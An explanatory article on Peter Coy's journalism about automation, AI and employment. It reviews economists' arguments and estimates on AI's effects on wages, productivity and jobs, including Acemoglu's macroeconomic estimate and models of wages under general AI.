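# Peter Coy's journalism on artificial intelligence, jobs and risk

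## Peter Coy's career and his early writing on automation

Peter Coy is an American journalist who explains economics to general readers. He worked for more than thirty years at BusinessWeek and its successor, Bloomberg Businessweek, then wrote an economics newsletter for the Opinion section of The New York Times from 2021 to February 2025. Artificial intelligence (AI) became one of his subjects at the Times. He now freelances.

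Coy, who is not an economist, interviews economists and explains their answers to general readers. His columns are worth studying because they show which economists' ideas about AI and work reached a mass audience, and in what form. They also reflect his choice of sources, and another reporter on the same beat would have interviewed different economists.

### Career

Coy earned a history degree at Cornell University and started out at a newspaper in Waterbury, Connecticut. He joined the Associated Press in 1980 as an editor in Albany, moved to its Rochester bureau, and wrote business news in New York from 1985. BusinessWeek hired him in 1989 to edit its telecommunications coverage, and he took over technology coverage in 1992. After more than seven years on those two beats, he moved to the economics desk as associate editor in 1997 and headed it from 2001, according to *Peter Coy*, a speaker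 biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

Coy made the switch because a colleague left town and a job opened up. He said in *Peter Coy*, a St. Louis Fed podcast interview for economics teachers, that his only formal training was a year of college economics. He learned the rest at work, mostly from his editor Michael Mandel, who had a Harvard doctorate in the subject. Before starting, he bought a used textbook and went through the graphs until he could redraw them.

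For most of his time at the Times, Coy published three newsletters a week. Chris Roush's *Coy's economics newsletter at NY Times to end next month* quotes a staff note in which Kathleen Kingsbury, the head of Opinion, listed AI among the topics on which Coy had answered readers' questions. The last issue went out on February 7, 2025. Since then he has written for The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet. The Free Press's *Peter Coy* lists eight articles from March 2025 to January 2026, including one on whether AI is a financial bubble. He also writes a free Substack newsletter, Economics for Everyone, which comes out twice a week and has had 89 issues, according to Reletter's directory page, *Economics for Everyone*.

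His book, *Economics Without Numbers*, is not out yet. Bulk Bookstore lists W. W. Norton as the publisher and April 6, 2027 as the release date.

### Explaining economics by metaphor

The book collects more than 500 metaphors. Coy also spoke about metaphor to the American Economic Association on January 3, 2026. In *Teaching Economics Through Blueberry Pie and Cobras*, Coy (2026) introduced himself as a history major who had learned on the job and had interviewed most of the Nobel laureates in economics from the past 25 years. He argued that metaphors help reach readers who tune out at "diminishing marginal utility" but understand eating too much at a buffet.

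The blueberry pie in the title comes from a legend about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. He has broken a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the addition of cherry should not reverse his choice between apple and blueberry. Coy uses the story to explain Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. It is silly for one person to order this way, but an electorate can easily do the same thing when a third candidate enters and takes votes from the leader.

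Coy's pie example introduces the problem quickly but leaves out the conditions of Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one group ranking can avoid the pie problem while also accepting any set of individual rankings, respecting unanimous preferences and preventing any single voter from dictating the result. Coy reduces all of this to a phrase about capturing the preferences of the group. That simplification is reasonable for newspaper readers, and he told the St. Louis Fed interviewer that teachers should start with the metaphor and then move on to the graphs and equations.

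Coy acknowledges that metaphors can mislead. His standard example is the government that must "tighten its belt" in hard times. A family that spends less keeps more of its income, because that income comes from somewhere else. When a government cuts spending in a recession, someone loses income and spends less in turn, which deepens the slump. This is ordinary Keynesian reasoning, though economists still argue about how big the effect is. Coy's remedy is to replace bad metaphors with good ones, but even good ones are inaccurate in some respects. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom he quotes on the same point, asks for the more demanding step of examining all metaphors.

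His claim that research "proves" metaphors work in the classroom is too strong for the studies on his slides. A 2019 thesis by Anqi Guo in Hong Kong offers relevant evidence: students who heard lectures built on deliberate metaphors did better on tests than students who got textbook teaching. But a Russian study found only that more competent writers of English used more metaphors, which could mean that competence comes first. A Dutch study tracked eye movements and found that readers spent longer on deliberate metaphors, which doesn't show that they learned more.

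### Productivity, automation and the task model

One of the misconceptions Coy would most like teachers to correct is the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go around. This fallacy bears directly on machines and jobs.

Productivity is output per hour of work, so the hours an employer needs equal output divided by productivity. Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves with 100 hours of labor, or 10 loaves an hour, and a new oven raises that to 12.5. If the bakery still sells 1,000 loaves, it needs only 80 hours, and somebody loses work. If bread gets cheaper and sales rise to 1,250 loaves, it needs 100 hours again. The fallacy is to assume that sales never change, but the assumption that they always rise enough to preserve the hours is no better founded. Even when total hours don't fall, the new hours may go to different people at different pay.

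Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. Augmentation means using a machine to make a person more capable at work, and Coy's word for it is "empower." The two are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Economists handle this difficulty with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine.

In August 2000, a BusinessWeek essay, which a blog later reposted as Midcoast Magnet's *Creative Economy* (2010), observed that fast-food cashiers now punched a button for each food item instead of keying in a price. The register had automated that one task, and cashiers still took the order, collected the money and handed over the bag. The change probably made them faster, which looks like augmentation. But the job also required less skill (BusinessWeek's word was "de-skill"), so more people could do it, which tends to hold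 wages down.

Automation sometimes eliminates all of a job's tasks. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and the occupation then disappeared. In Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), the editor of an academic economics journal compares that example with his own job. The internet changed many of his tasks, but he still has the job and thinks he probably does it better.

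The mix of jobs in an economy and the mix of tasks within those jobs change at the same time, as Levy and Murnane described in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005). In the two years to August 2005, computers and cheaper foreign workers were eliminating some American work, while total non-farm employment grew by 3.7 million. Even an accurate count of the tasks lost to machines is therefore not enough to work out the change in employment.

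It can't give the change in wages either. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but one became easier to enter and paid less, while the other became harder to enter and paid more. The effect depends largely on which tasks the machine takes over. Automating the hard tasks lets more people do the remaining work, while automating the easy ones leaves work that requires more expertise, which fewer people have.

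### The magazine articles before ChatGPT

Coy's only confirmed magazine article on automation from before November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, is a signed piece from 2013. He may also have written a BusinessWeek piece on the future of work in March 2004, but this is unconfirmed. Two earlier items give a sense of the outlook at the magazine where he worked.

The first, "The Creative Economy," is the essay with the cashiers. It introduced a special double issue dated August 28, 2000, when Coy was associate economics editor. The text at Midcoast Magnet has no byline, so it is evidence of the magazine's view, not his. That view was optimistic. If productivity rose 3 percent a year, less than its recent rate, output per hour would double in 25 years, and living standards would rise directly with it.

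The arithmetic is right, since growth of 3 percent a year multiplies output per hour by about 2.09 over 25 years. The weak part was the 3 percent assumption. The economist Robert Gordon held that the productivity burst of the 1990s was never repeated, and Prospect's *Is technology set to steal your job?* gives average US productivity growth from 1972 to 2012 as 1.59 percent a year. At that rate, output per hour rises by 48 percent in 25 years and takes about 44 years to double. This is only a rough comparison, because Gordon's period begins long before the essay and ends halfway through the 25 years it covers. Still, BusinessWeek based its 25-year projection on a few exceptional years.

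The word "directly" is also questionable. Output per hour is an average, so it can rise even while people whose tasks were automated earn less. Agence Eliane Benisti's *Economics Without Numbers de Peter Coy*, a publicity text for Coy's book, mentions the rising tide that lifts all boats and adds "supposedly" in brackets.

In August 2007 Coy went on public radio to discuss a BusinessWeek poll for another double issue, on the future of work. He had contributed at least one of the questions. He said in Marketplace's *Workplace outlook* (2007) that he was pleasantly surprised by how satisfied people were with their jobs and how hopeful they felt about the coming decade. Hardly anyone seemed afraid of machines. When pollsters asked what scared them most, 4 percent of men and 7 percent of women chose "my computer," while 52 percent of men and 46 percent of women chose China, according to AchieveMax's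 *Tomorrow’s Work Place*.

Those numbers are weak evidence. Respondents had to pick one fear from a list that also included their boss and their spouse, and "my computer" sounds more like a machine that crashes than one that takes over your work. The 2,000 people surveyed were middle managers or higher, who had less to fear than other workers. The worst recession in decades began within months.

The mood had changed by the time of the signed article, *What Happened to Work?* (Coy, 2013), published in Bloomberg Businessweek on May 9, 2013. It began with people scraping by in Queens, New York. Only 58.6 percent of American civilians aged 16 and over had jobs that April, a lower share than at the worst of the 2007–09 recession. Coy grouped the explanations for this under supply and demand.

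On the supply side, workers lacked the skills that employers wanted. Coy cited the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who argued that the US economy thrived when the country led the world in high school graduation and stagnated as other countries caught up. Unemployment rates seemed consistent with this argument, at 3.9 percent for college graduates and 11.6 percent for people who had not finished high school. The underlying idea, which economists call skill-biased technical change (Coy's article calls it "skill-based"), is that new technology raises demand for educated workers more than for others.

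Coy then cited a study that challenged this view. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand, three economists in Canada, found that the "cognitive content" of the tasks done by employed college graduates peaked in 2000 and then fell fairly steadily. On their account, graduates were taking jobs beneath their qualifications and pushing less educated workers into lower-level jobs or out of work. This would explain the gap in unemployment rates even if no job had become harder. The finding also casts doubt on BusinessWeek's forecast in 2000 of a chronic shortage of skilled help, because by this measure the demand for skill peaked that year. Coy noted that other labor economists had yet to scrutinize the study, and wrote that many people would have to rethink the role of education if it held up.

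Those who blamed weak demand said the economy was running too slowly to create jobs. Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, told Bloomberg Markets that the skills argument resurfaces whenever unemployment rises. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund attributed only half a percentage point of the jobless rate to the skills mismatch. Coy concluded that both supply and demand were weak, but his figures suggest that weak demand was the bigger problem. There were about 3.8 million openings for more than 11 million people looking for work, so even perfect training would have left some 7 million without a job.

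Coy wrote very little about automation in the piece. He said that offshoring and automation "loom large," and illustrated offshoring with accounting work that cost $70,000 in Northern Virginia and about $23,000 in India. For automation he gave no measurements, only a quotation from the head of the recruiting firm Korn/Ferry, who told him that this was "a Jetsons economy" in which technology was "massively disintermediating jobs."

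Others made stronger versions of the claim. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* (2013) described the argument by MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that computers were largely responsible for the sluggish job growth of the previous 10 to 15 years. In 2017, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a paper that found industrial robots reduced employment and wages, according to Axios' *Daron Acemoglu*. Researchers at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, replied that automation had displaced workers in particular occupations and industries, but that there was no basis for blaming it for overall joblessness. They blamed policy on trade, unions and labor standards instead.

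Events since 2013 favor the demand camp. US unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent by early 2020 while computers and robots kept spreading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines had caused much of the joblessness Coy was writing about. Machines may still have lowered pay or eliminated jobs in particular trades, since a national unemployment rate would not show either effect. Coy chose better sources when he returned to the question for the Times in March 2024, interviewing Acemoglu, Restrepo and David Autor (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *New York Times Opinion*, 2024).

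## Whether AI will replace workers or make them more capable

Coy wrote three New York Times columns on whether AI will replace workers or help them, dated January 24, 2024, March 22, 2024 and January 13, 2025. In all three he took the threat to jobs seriously but was more hopeful than not.

Coy had come across the main idea before ChatGPT existed. In *A new book argues that unions can embrace technology that eliminates jobs*, Coy (2022) interviewed the MIT labor economist David Autor about a book in which Autor and two colleagues held engineers partly responsible for what happens to workers, because the machines they design can empower or disempower people. Autor also told Coy that "most people's fear of technology is really a fear of capitalism." That remark points to a difficulty with the later columns, since the people who design a machine don't control how employers use it.

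### The argument in the columns

The January 2024 column opens with a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Coy then says that things don't have to turn out badly. He writes that gardeners use hoes and rakes instead of their bare hands, and that AI could be the hoes and rakes of this century, in a passage that Community Jameel's *AI should be a tool, not a curse* reproduces. The column reported the launch of the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Autor co-directs. At the kickoff event, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize later that year, said that "AI will do whatever we choose it to do," according to MIT News.

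A year later, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Us or Empower Us?* (Coy, 2025) made the case more fully. It argues that developers can design AI to help people instead of replacing them, and that most technologies over the centuries did help people or else created new products. From this, Coy concludes that there is no reason to race toward a world without work. He closes with the line "The future is not preordained," from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

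This conclusion claims little. It holds if there is any real choice in the matter, and it leaves open how likely the good outcome is. Coy's sources were careful to distinguish what is possible from what is likely. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) says his thesis is a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. A newspaper reader could easily miss this distinction and take more comfort from the columns than they justify.

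In his March 2024 column, "Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs? This Economist Suggests Maybe Not," Coy took up a separate argument, based on comparative advantage. The economist in the headline is probably Noah Smith. Five days earlier, Smith (2024) had argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid work even if AI did everything better, provided that something limits the supply of AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can handle a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a doctor's version is worth $200. If the same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor. Together they then produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 plus the value of whatever else the doctor can find to do.

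The example shows why there would still be work for the doctor, but not how much it would pay. Smith acknowledges that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once the land and care they needed had better uses. People and AI compete for energy in the same way. In a 2026 repost, Smith stressed that the good outcome was only a possibility and might depend on limiting the land and energy that data centers can use.

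### Whether anyone will choose to help workers

Brynjolfsson calls the danger the "Turing Trap." In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to judge a computer's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this led researchers to pursue the wrong goal, building machines that behave like people instead of machines that help them. He told an audience that included Coy that Henry Ford didn't try to build a car that mimicked walking. In Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay, the trap is that workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change course. Coy leaves this step out, though he does imagine unemployed masses living on the charity of billionaires.

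The Ford comparison supports Brynjolfsson's argument less than it seems to, because machines can replace workers without imitating them. Cars put coachmen out of work, and automatic switches eliminated telephone operators' jobs. A machine replaces a worker when it produces the same result for less money, so giving up on imitation would not by itself protect anybody. Brynjolfsson's point about imagination is stronger. When he talked to doctors, lawyers and chief executives about generative AI in 2023, they first thought about which human task it could replace, but he believed most of the value lay in doing new things, according to remarks quoted by OODA Loop.

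Coy pairs the Turing Trap with "so-so technology," Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for machines that replace workers without raising productivity much. The usual example is supermarket self-checkout. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, describes four kiosks and one attendant replacing four cashiers. If, to use invented figures, a cashier or attendant costs $40,000 a year and a kiosk costs $25,000, the store's checkout bill falls from $160,000 to $140,000. Three people lose their jobs for a saving of $20,000, which is too little to cut prices noticeably or create much demand for labor elsewhere. If the kiosks cost $5,000 each, the store would save $100,000, and cheaper groceries would leave shoppers with money to spend on other things that people make.

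So a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, reaches a similar view about AI: automation can be good for workers, through falling prices and the rising value of tasks that machines can't do, but only if the machines are vastly better than the labor they replace. The store in the example will install the expensive kiosks regardless, because it still makes a $20,000 profit. Developers may well be able to build something more helpful, but the main problem with Coy's first premise is that their customers are employers, who have no reason to count the cashiers' losses.

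Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson argued in February 2026 that AI will often be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it makes mistakes. As Conversable Economist reports their argument, an automated system has to be nearly flawless to run unsupervised, but a tool such as a stethoscope only has to help the doctor do better. On this view, self-interest will push many firms to use AI to augment their workers. But the three economists worry that business habits and a tax code that favors machinery over training push firms toward replacing them.

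Design matters within these limits. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor and James Manyika, the Google executive whom Coy quoted in 2025, describe a system that read chest X-rays and offered its own diagnosis. A radiologist who disagreed could only accept the machine's guess or stay with hers. Software built for collaboration might have helped the two reach a diagnosis that neither had considered.

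But AI's unreliability is poor long-term protection for jobs, because every improvement in the models weakens the case for keeping a person involved. It is also hard to separate AI designed to replace workers from AI designed to make them more capable. The same software that drafts contracts for a paralegal can let a law firm take on more clients or employ fewer paralegals. Coy's list of AI that extends human reach ends with Google's "agentic systems," which he describes as intelligent agents working for people, but an agent that completes a whole assignment for a manager may also be doing what an employee used to do.

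### Whether past technology is a guide

"Empowering workers might seem utopian but it's the historical norm," Coy wrote in 2025. He gave the mechanized loom as an example of a technology that made people more effective, but it fits his argument poorly. Factories quickly wiped out Britain's handloom weavers after 1815, and Autor, in an essay published eleven months before Coy's column, used them to show that the Luddites had good reason to be afraid. Industrial productivity surged, but working-class living standards did not start rising for five decades.

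Both accounts of the loom can be true, because it made the average textile worker far more productive and ruined the people who had been weaving by hand. Coy's "norm" is an average over everybody and over a long time, so it is of little use to a particular worker in a particular decade. The best evidence for his side is the creation of new kinds of work. Tawil notes that by 2018, six in ten jobs were in occupations that had appeared since 1940. Electricity created a good deal of such work, including jobs for engineers. Gans points out in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that electricity didn't raise productivity much until whole systems had changed, which took decades.

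Computers are the most recent precedent and a discouraging one. In Autor's account, they took over the work of clerks and typists, which followed explicit rules, and made professionals more productive by making information easier to get. Many people who would once have had clerical jobs went into cleaning, food service and personal care, which pushed down wages there, and inequality rose for four decades as a result.

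AI could also break the pattern. Earlier machines usually improved over decades, changed a few industries at a time and left people with obvious things to do, such as loading and operating them. Tawil reports the argument, made by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others, that AI improves within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once, leaving them fewer places to go. New jobs may still appear, but these differences make the historical record less reassuring than Coy's phrase implies.

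### Autor's case that AI can spread expertise

Autor gives the most developed argument that AI might be better for ordinary workers than computers were. He starts by comparing air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. In his account, expertise raises pay when a job requires it and few people have it. Controllers take years to acquire their skill, while almost anyone can be a crossing guard.

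Conventional software can only follow steps that a programmer has written down. Much of what a doctor or lawyer knows can't be written down, which is why computers assisted professionals and replaced clerks. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up some of this unspoken judgment. Autor therefore calls it an "inversion technology." It could guide people with some relevant training through decisions that only elite professionals now make. In his standard example, which Fortune's *Will AI increase inequality as much as the last tech boom?* (2024) summarizes, nurse practitioners with the right AI tools could do much more of the work once limited to doctors. Wages in the middle would rise and medical care would get cheaper.

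The argument is clever, but it has a weakness. By Autor's own definition, expertise pays because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to many people also lowers its price. Nurse practitioners gain as long as the tool is useless without their training. Once a less trained person can use it equally well, or it works alone, they lose their premium too. Autor thinks tools are usually hazardous in untrained hands (he mentions a home hobbyist with a nail gun), which is plausible for medicine.

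Autor expected in early 2024 that AI's main role would be advising people, which is less plausible for office work now than it was then. He described AI as untrustworthy with facts and numbers, but by March 2026 OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was producing finished work. According to Tawil, expert judges rated its answers as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time on a set of professional tasks that took people seven hours on average.

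### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu was reassuring for a different reason. He expected AI's effects, good or bad, to be small for a while. He told Coy that an upper bound on the share of jobs affected by AI and computer vision within ten years was "less than 10 percent." The remark appears in an undated MIT News clip, almost certainly from the March 2024 column, for which Coy interviewed him.

The clip does not define "affected," which does not mean eliminated. Acemoglu may have had in mind a study of computer vision by MIT researchers. MIT IDE (2024) reports that 36 percent of jobs in US non-farm businesses included at least one task that computer vision could do, and that 8 percent of all jobs included one that would be worth automating. He may also have been rounding up his own estimate, given in Fortune (2024), that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade.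 By October 2024, this had become 5 percent of jobs "heavily impacted" in the summary of a Bloomberg interview, *AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs, Says MIT Economist* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2024).

The number of jobs AI eliminates depends partly on how the tasks it takes over are spread among workers. Imagine a company of 100 people with 20 tasks each, where AI takes over 5 percent of the 2,000 tasks. If everyone loses one task, AI has affected every job and eliminated none. If the 100 tasks all belong to the same five people, those five are out of work and the other 95 keep all their tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026) complain in *Expertise* that economists habitually treat exposure to AI as if it meant job loss.

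The 4.6 percent comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which Acemoglu first circulated in April 2024. The paper uses three numbers and Hulten's theorem to estimate how AI affects productivity. The theorem says that when one part of the economy gets cheaper to run, total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labor and capital together) rises by that part's share of the economy times the cost saving.

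About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, are exposed to AI. About 23 percent of those would be worth handing to it within ten years, and 0.20 × 0.23 gives the 4.6 percent. Experiments with AI tools suggested that they cut labor costs by 27 percent on average. Labor is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes a first version with 0.71 percent. Acemoglu then argued that even this was too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. That is probably the origin of the 0.55 percent he was still giving in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

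The arithmetic is fine, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling all three makes the result eight times as large.

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 40% | 46% | 28.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | 1.5% |

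Only the first row is Acemoglu's. The last is rough even as arithmetic, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes.

The 23 percent is the least reliable input. It comes from the computer vision study, and Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT IDE that it was the share of suitable tasks that were economically attractive to automate "today." Acemoglu applied it to all AI for the next ten years. The share is likely to be higher for language models, because a chatbot subscription is cheap and covers many tasks, while a vision system that a firm has to set up for its own production line is expensive. The share is also likely to grow as prices fall.

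Other economists have used different numbers in the same formula. Aghion and Bunel read the experimental evidence more generously and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu expects in a decade. Analysts at Anthropic, which sells AI models, estimated 1.8 points a year in January 2026, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and bottlenecks, according to *AI Economics* (2026). They skipped the 23 percent step because they reasoned that people who already use the company's model must find it worthwhile. That assumption is fair for current users but may not hold for everyone else.

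*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different complaint, that the formula counts only some of the channels through which AI could raise output. It omits new products and faster scientific research, for instance, because they aren't cheaper versions of existing tasks. Acemoglu has a reasonable answer to part of this. He said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* that nobody yet knows where the new tasks will come from. But leaving them out still amounts to counting them as zero. In the comparison by AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts that include such effects run as high as 30 percent of extra growth a year, against a low of 0.1 percent.

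### Evidence from 2026

AI has become much more capable since Coy's last column on the subject. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Many of these projects would take a person days. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The best score was 4.17 percent in March 2026, and Tawil cited that score as support for those who expect slow change. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

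Given that result, the first and third of Acemoglu's inputs, the range of tasks AI can do and how much it saves on them, now look too low for work done on a computer. The result is less relevant to construction, psychiatry and the other physical or social occupations he had ruled out, and it doesn't show what firms have adopted. If an agent succeeds on 41 percent of projects and a client can't tell which ones, the client still has to pay someone to check them all. Companies also have to reorganize work around the new tools, which is slow. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that Acemoglu was still saying in April 2026 that widespread automation would not arrive within the next few years. He could be right about that even if he underestimated the technology.

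National productivity statistics don't settle the question. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running research review, concluded that upward revisions to the US data were showing signs of gains from AI. He wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman, who had been unconvinced, now agreed with Brynjolfsson that the effect was real. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is close to the average since 1947. An effect as small as Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year would not show up in these data, and even half a point would be hard to separate from normal fluctuations.

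Evidence on jobs is also mixed. According to Jones, the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. An executive's explanation for layoffs isn't proof of their cause, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring. The introduction to *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force*, a 2026 New York Times panel that included Acemoglu, describes similar large layoffs and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced total employment.

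The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers is the decline in employment among young people. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations saw no such drop. Tawil notes that other researchers dispute how much of this is due to AI. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for Autor's view in particular, because he expects AI to help people who already have basic training and experience, and most of them get it in junior jobs.

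## Coy on machines that could do everything and on human extinction

Acemoglu's estimate and Autor's hopes both assume that there will still be plenty of work that AI can't do. Near the end of his January 2025 column, Coy briefly drops that assumption and writes that a day may come when AI is better at every conceivable human activity, including child-rearing. He takes the idea from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher whose book *Deep Utopia* Coy had covered in his April 5, 2024, newsletter. He calls such a future a "dystopian outcome" and says humanity has no reason to race toward it.

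AI that can do every task people can do is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some people fear that they would lose their income to it. Others fear that they would have enough to live on but nothing worth doing. Still others fear that AI would kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, which researchers call an existential risk. Coy's column is about lost income, and the book he covered is about lost purpose. The column does not discuss extinction, and the word "dystopian" does not indicate a view on it either way.

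### What a person could still earn

Noah Smith's comparative advantage argument leaves open how much people would earn once machines were better at everything. That depends on the price of machine time. Suppose a machine cooks 50 meals an hour and a person cooks 2. If machine time costs $1 an hour, the machine makes a meal for 2 cents, so nobody will pay a cook more than 4 cents an hour. If machine time costs $1,000 an hour, because machines are scarce and more valuable in other work, a machine-made meal costs $20 and the same cook can earn up to $40 an hour.

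Cooking is a bad choice of job for this person because the machine is 25 times as good at it. If the machine is only twice as good at looking after children, the person can charge up to half the price of machine time for childcare. That is 50 cents an hour if machine time costs $1 an hour, or $500 if it costs $1,000. This person's comparative advantage is therefore in childcare.

The cook who earns 4 cents an hour can still buy two meals with an hour's pay, because a meal costs 2 cents, leaving out the ingredients. Cheap machines lower prices along with pay, and people go hungry only if something that machines can't multiply, such as land or energy, becomes expensive. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, rests on this reasoning. Barnett uses a standard formula for output, A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where L is labor, K is capital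 and A is the level of technology. AGI can stand in for workers, so deploying it amounts to raising L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Ten times as much labor with no new capital cuts the wage by about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers completely. But suppose production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, so that b is only 0.3. Then growing both labor and capital tenfold still cuts the wage by about a fifth, unless technology improves by about a quarter.

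Barnett thinks technology could well compensate for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a lower limit on wages, because hunger reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. AGI would remove that limit, since a machine needs only energy. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. Even if they did, people could still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity.

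In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to machines that could do everything. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, which is plausible because the brain is finite, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

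The wages in the table below come from their formula. The calculation assumes that one machine does as much as one worker on any task machines can do, and that it is hard to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). A wage of 1 is what a worker earns when machines can do nothing.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 6 machines per worker |
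|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises pay at first, because machines do their tasks in abundance and the tasks that still need people limit total output. With three machines per worker, this benefit ends once machines can do three quarters of the tasks. After that, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and they earn no more than a machine does. Doubling the number of machines delays the fall in wages, which is why Korinek and Suh say wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them makes no difference to wages.

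"Collapse" therefore has a narrower meaning than a newspaper reader might think. In the table, the wage falls back to where it started, while total output is four or seven times as high. Nobody in the model is poor, because a single household does all the work and owns all the machines. Korinek and Suh find that wages do worse if minerals or other fixed resources run short, which brings their result closer to Barnett's.

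They also simulated different dates for full automation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. When Korinek and Suh put full automation at either end of that range, output grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, and wages collapsed as full automation approached. In another run, AI quickly automated a large block of work, such as office jobs, and then automation slowed. Wages collapsed again and recovered only after investment had caught up, so workers could go through a bad period even if AGI never arrived.

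Economists can accept all this reasoning and still disagree completely about future pay, since nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are or how fast companies can build machines. AI developers don't necessarily expect work to vanish. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle describes three scenarios from Anthropic. The "extreme" one has output growing 15.4 percent a year, enough to double in less than five years, with unemployment at 12 percent, or 18 percent among "cognitive" workers. That would be a severe jobs crisis, but most people would still be working. Coyle complains that economic research on AI concentrates on how much it could raise productivity, and that few researchers ask what the productivity will be for.

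### Bostrom's "Deep Utopia"

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. In this "solved world," no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental." He asks what would then give life meaning.

The book is an odd choice for an economics columnist. It has no central thesis. In a review titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that an older Bostrom gives a week of fictional lectures, with handouts and assigned readings, while three friends gatecrash and argue about them afterwards at the public baths.

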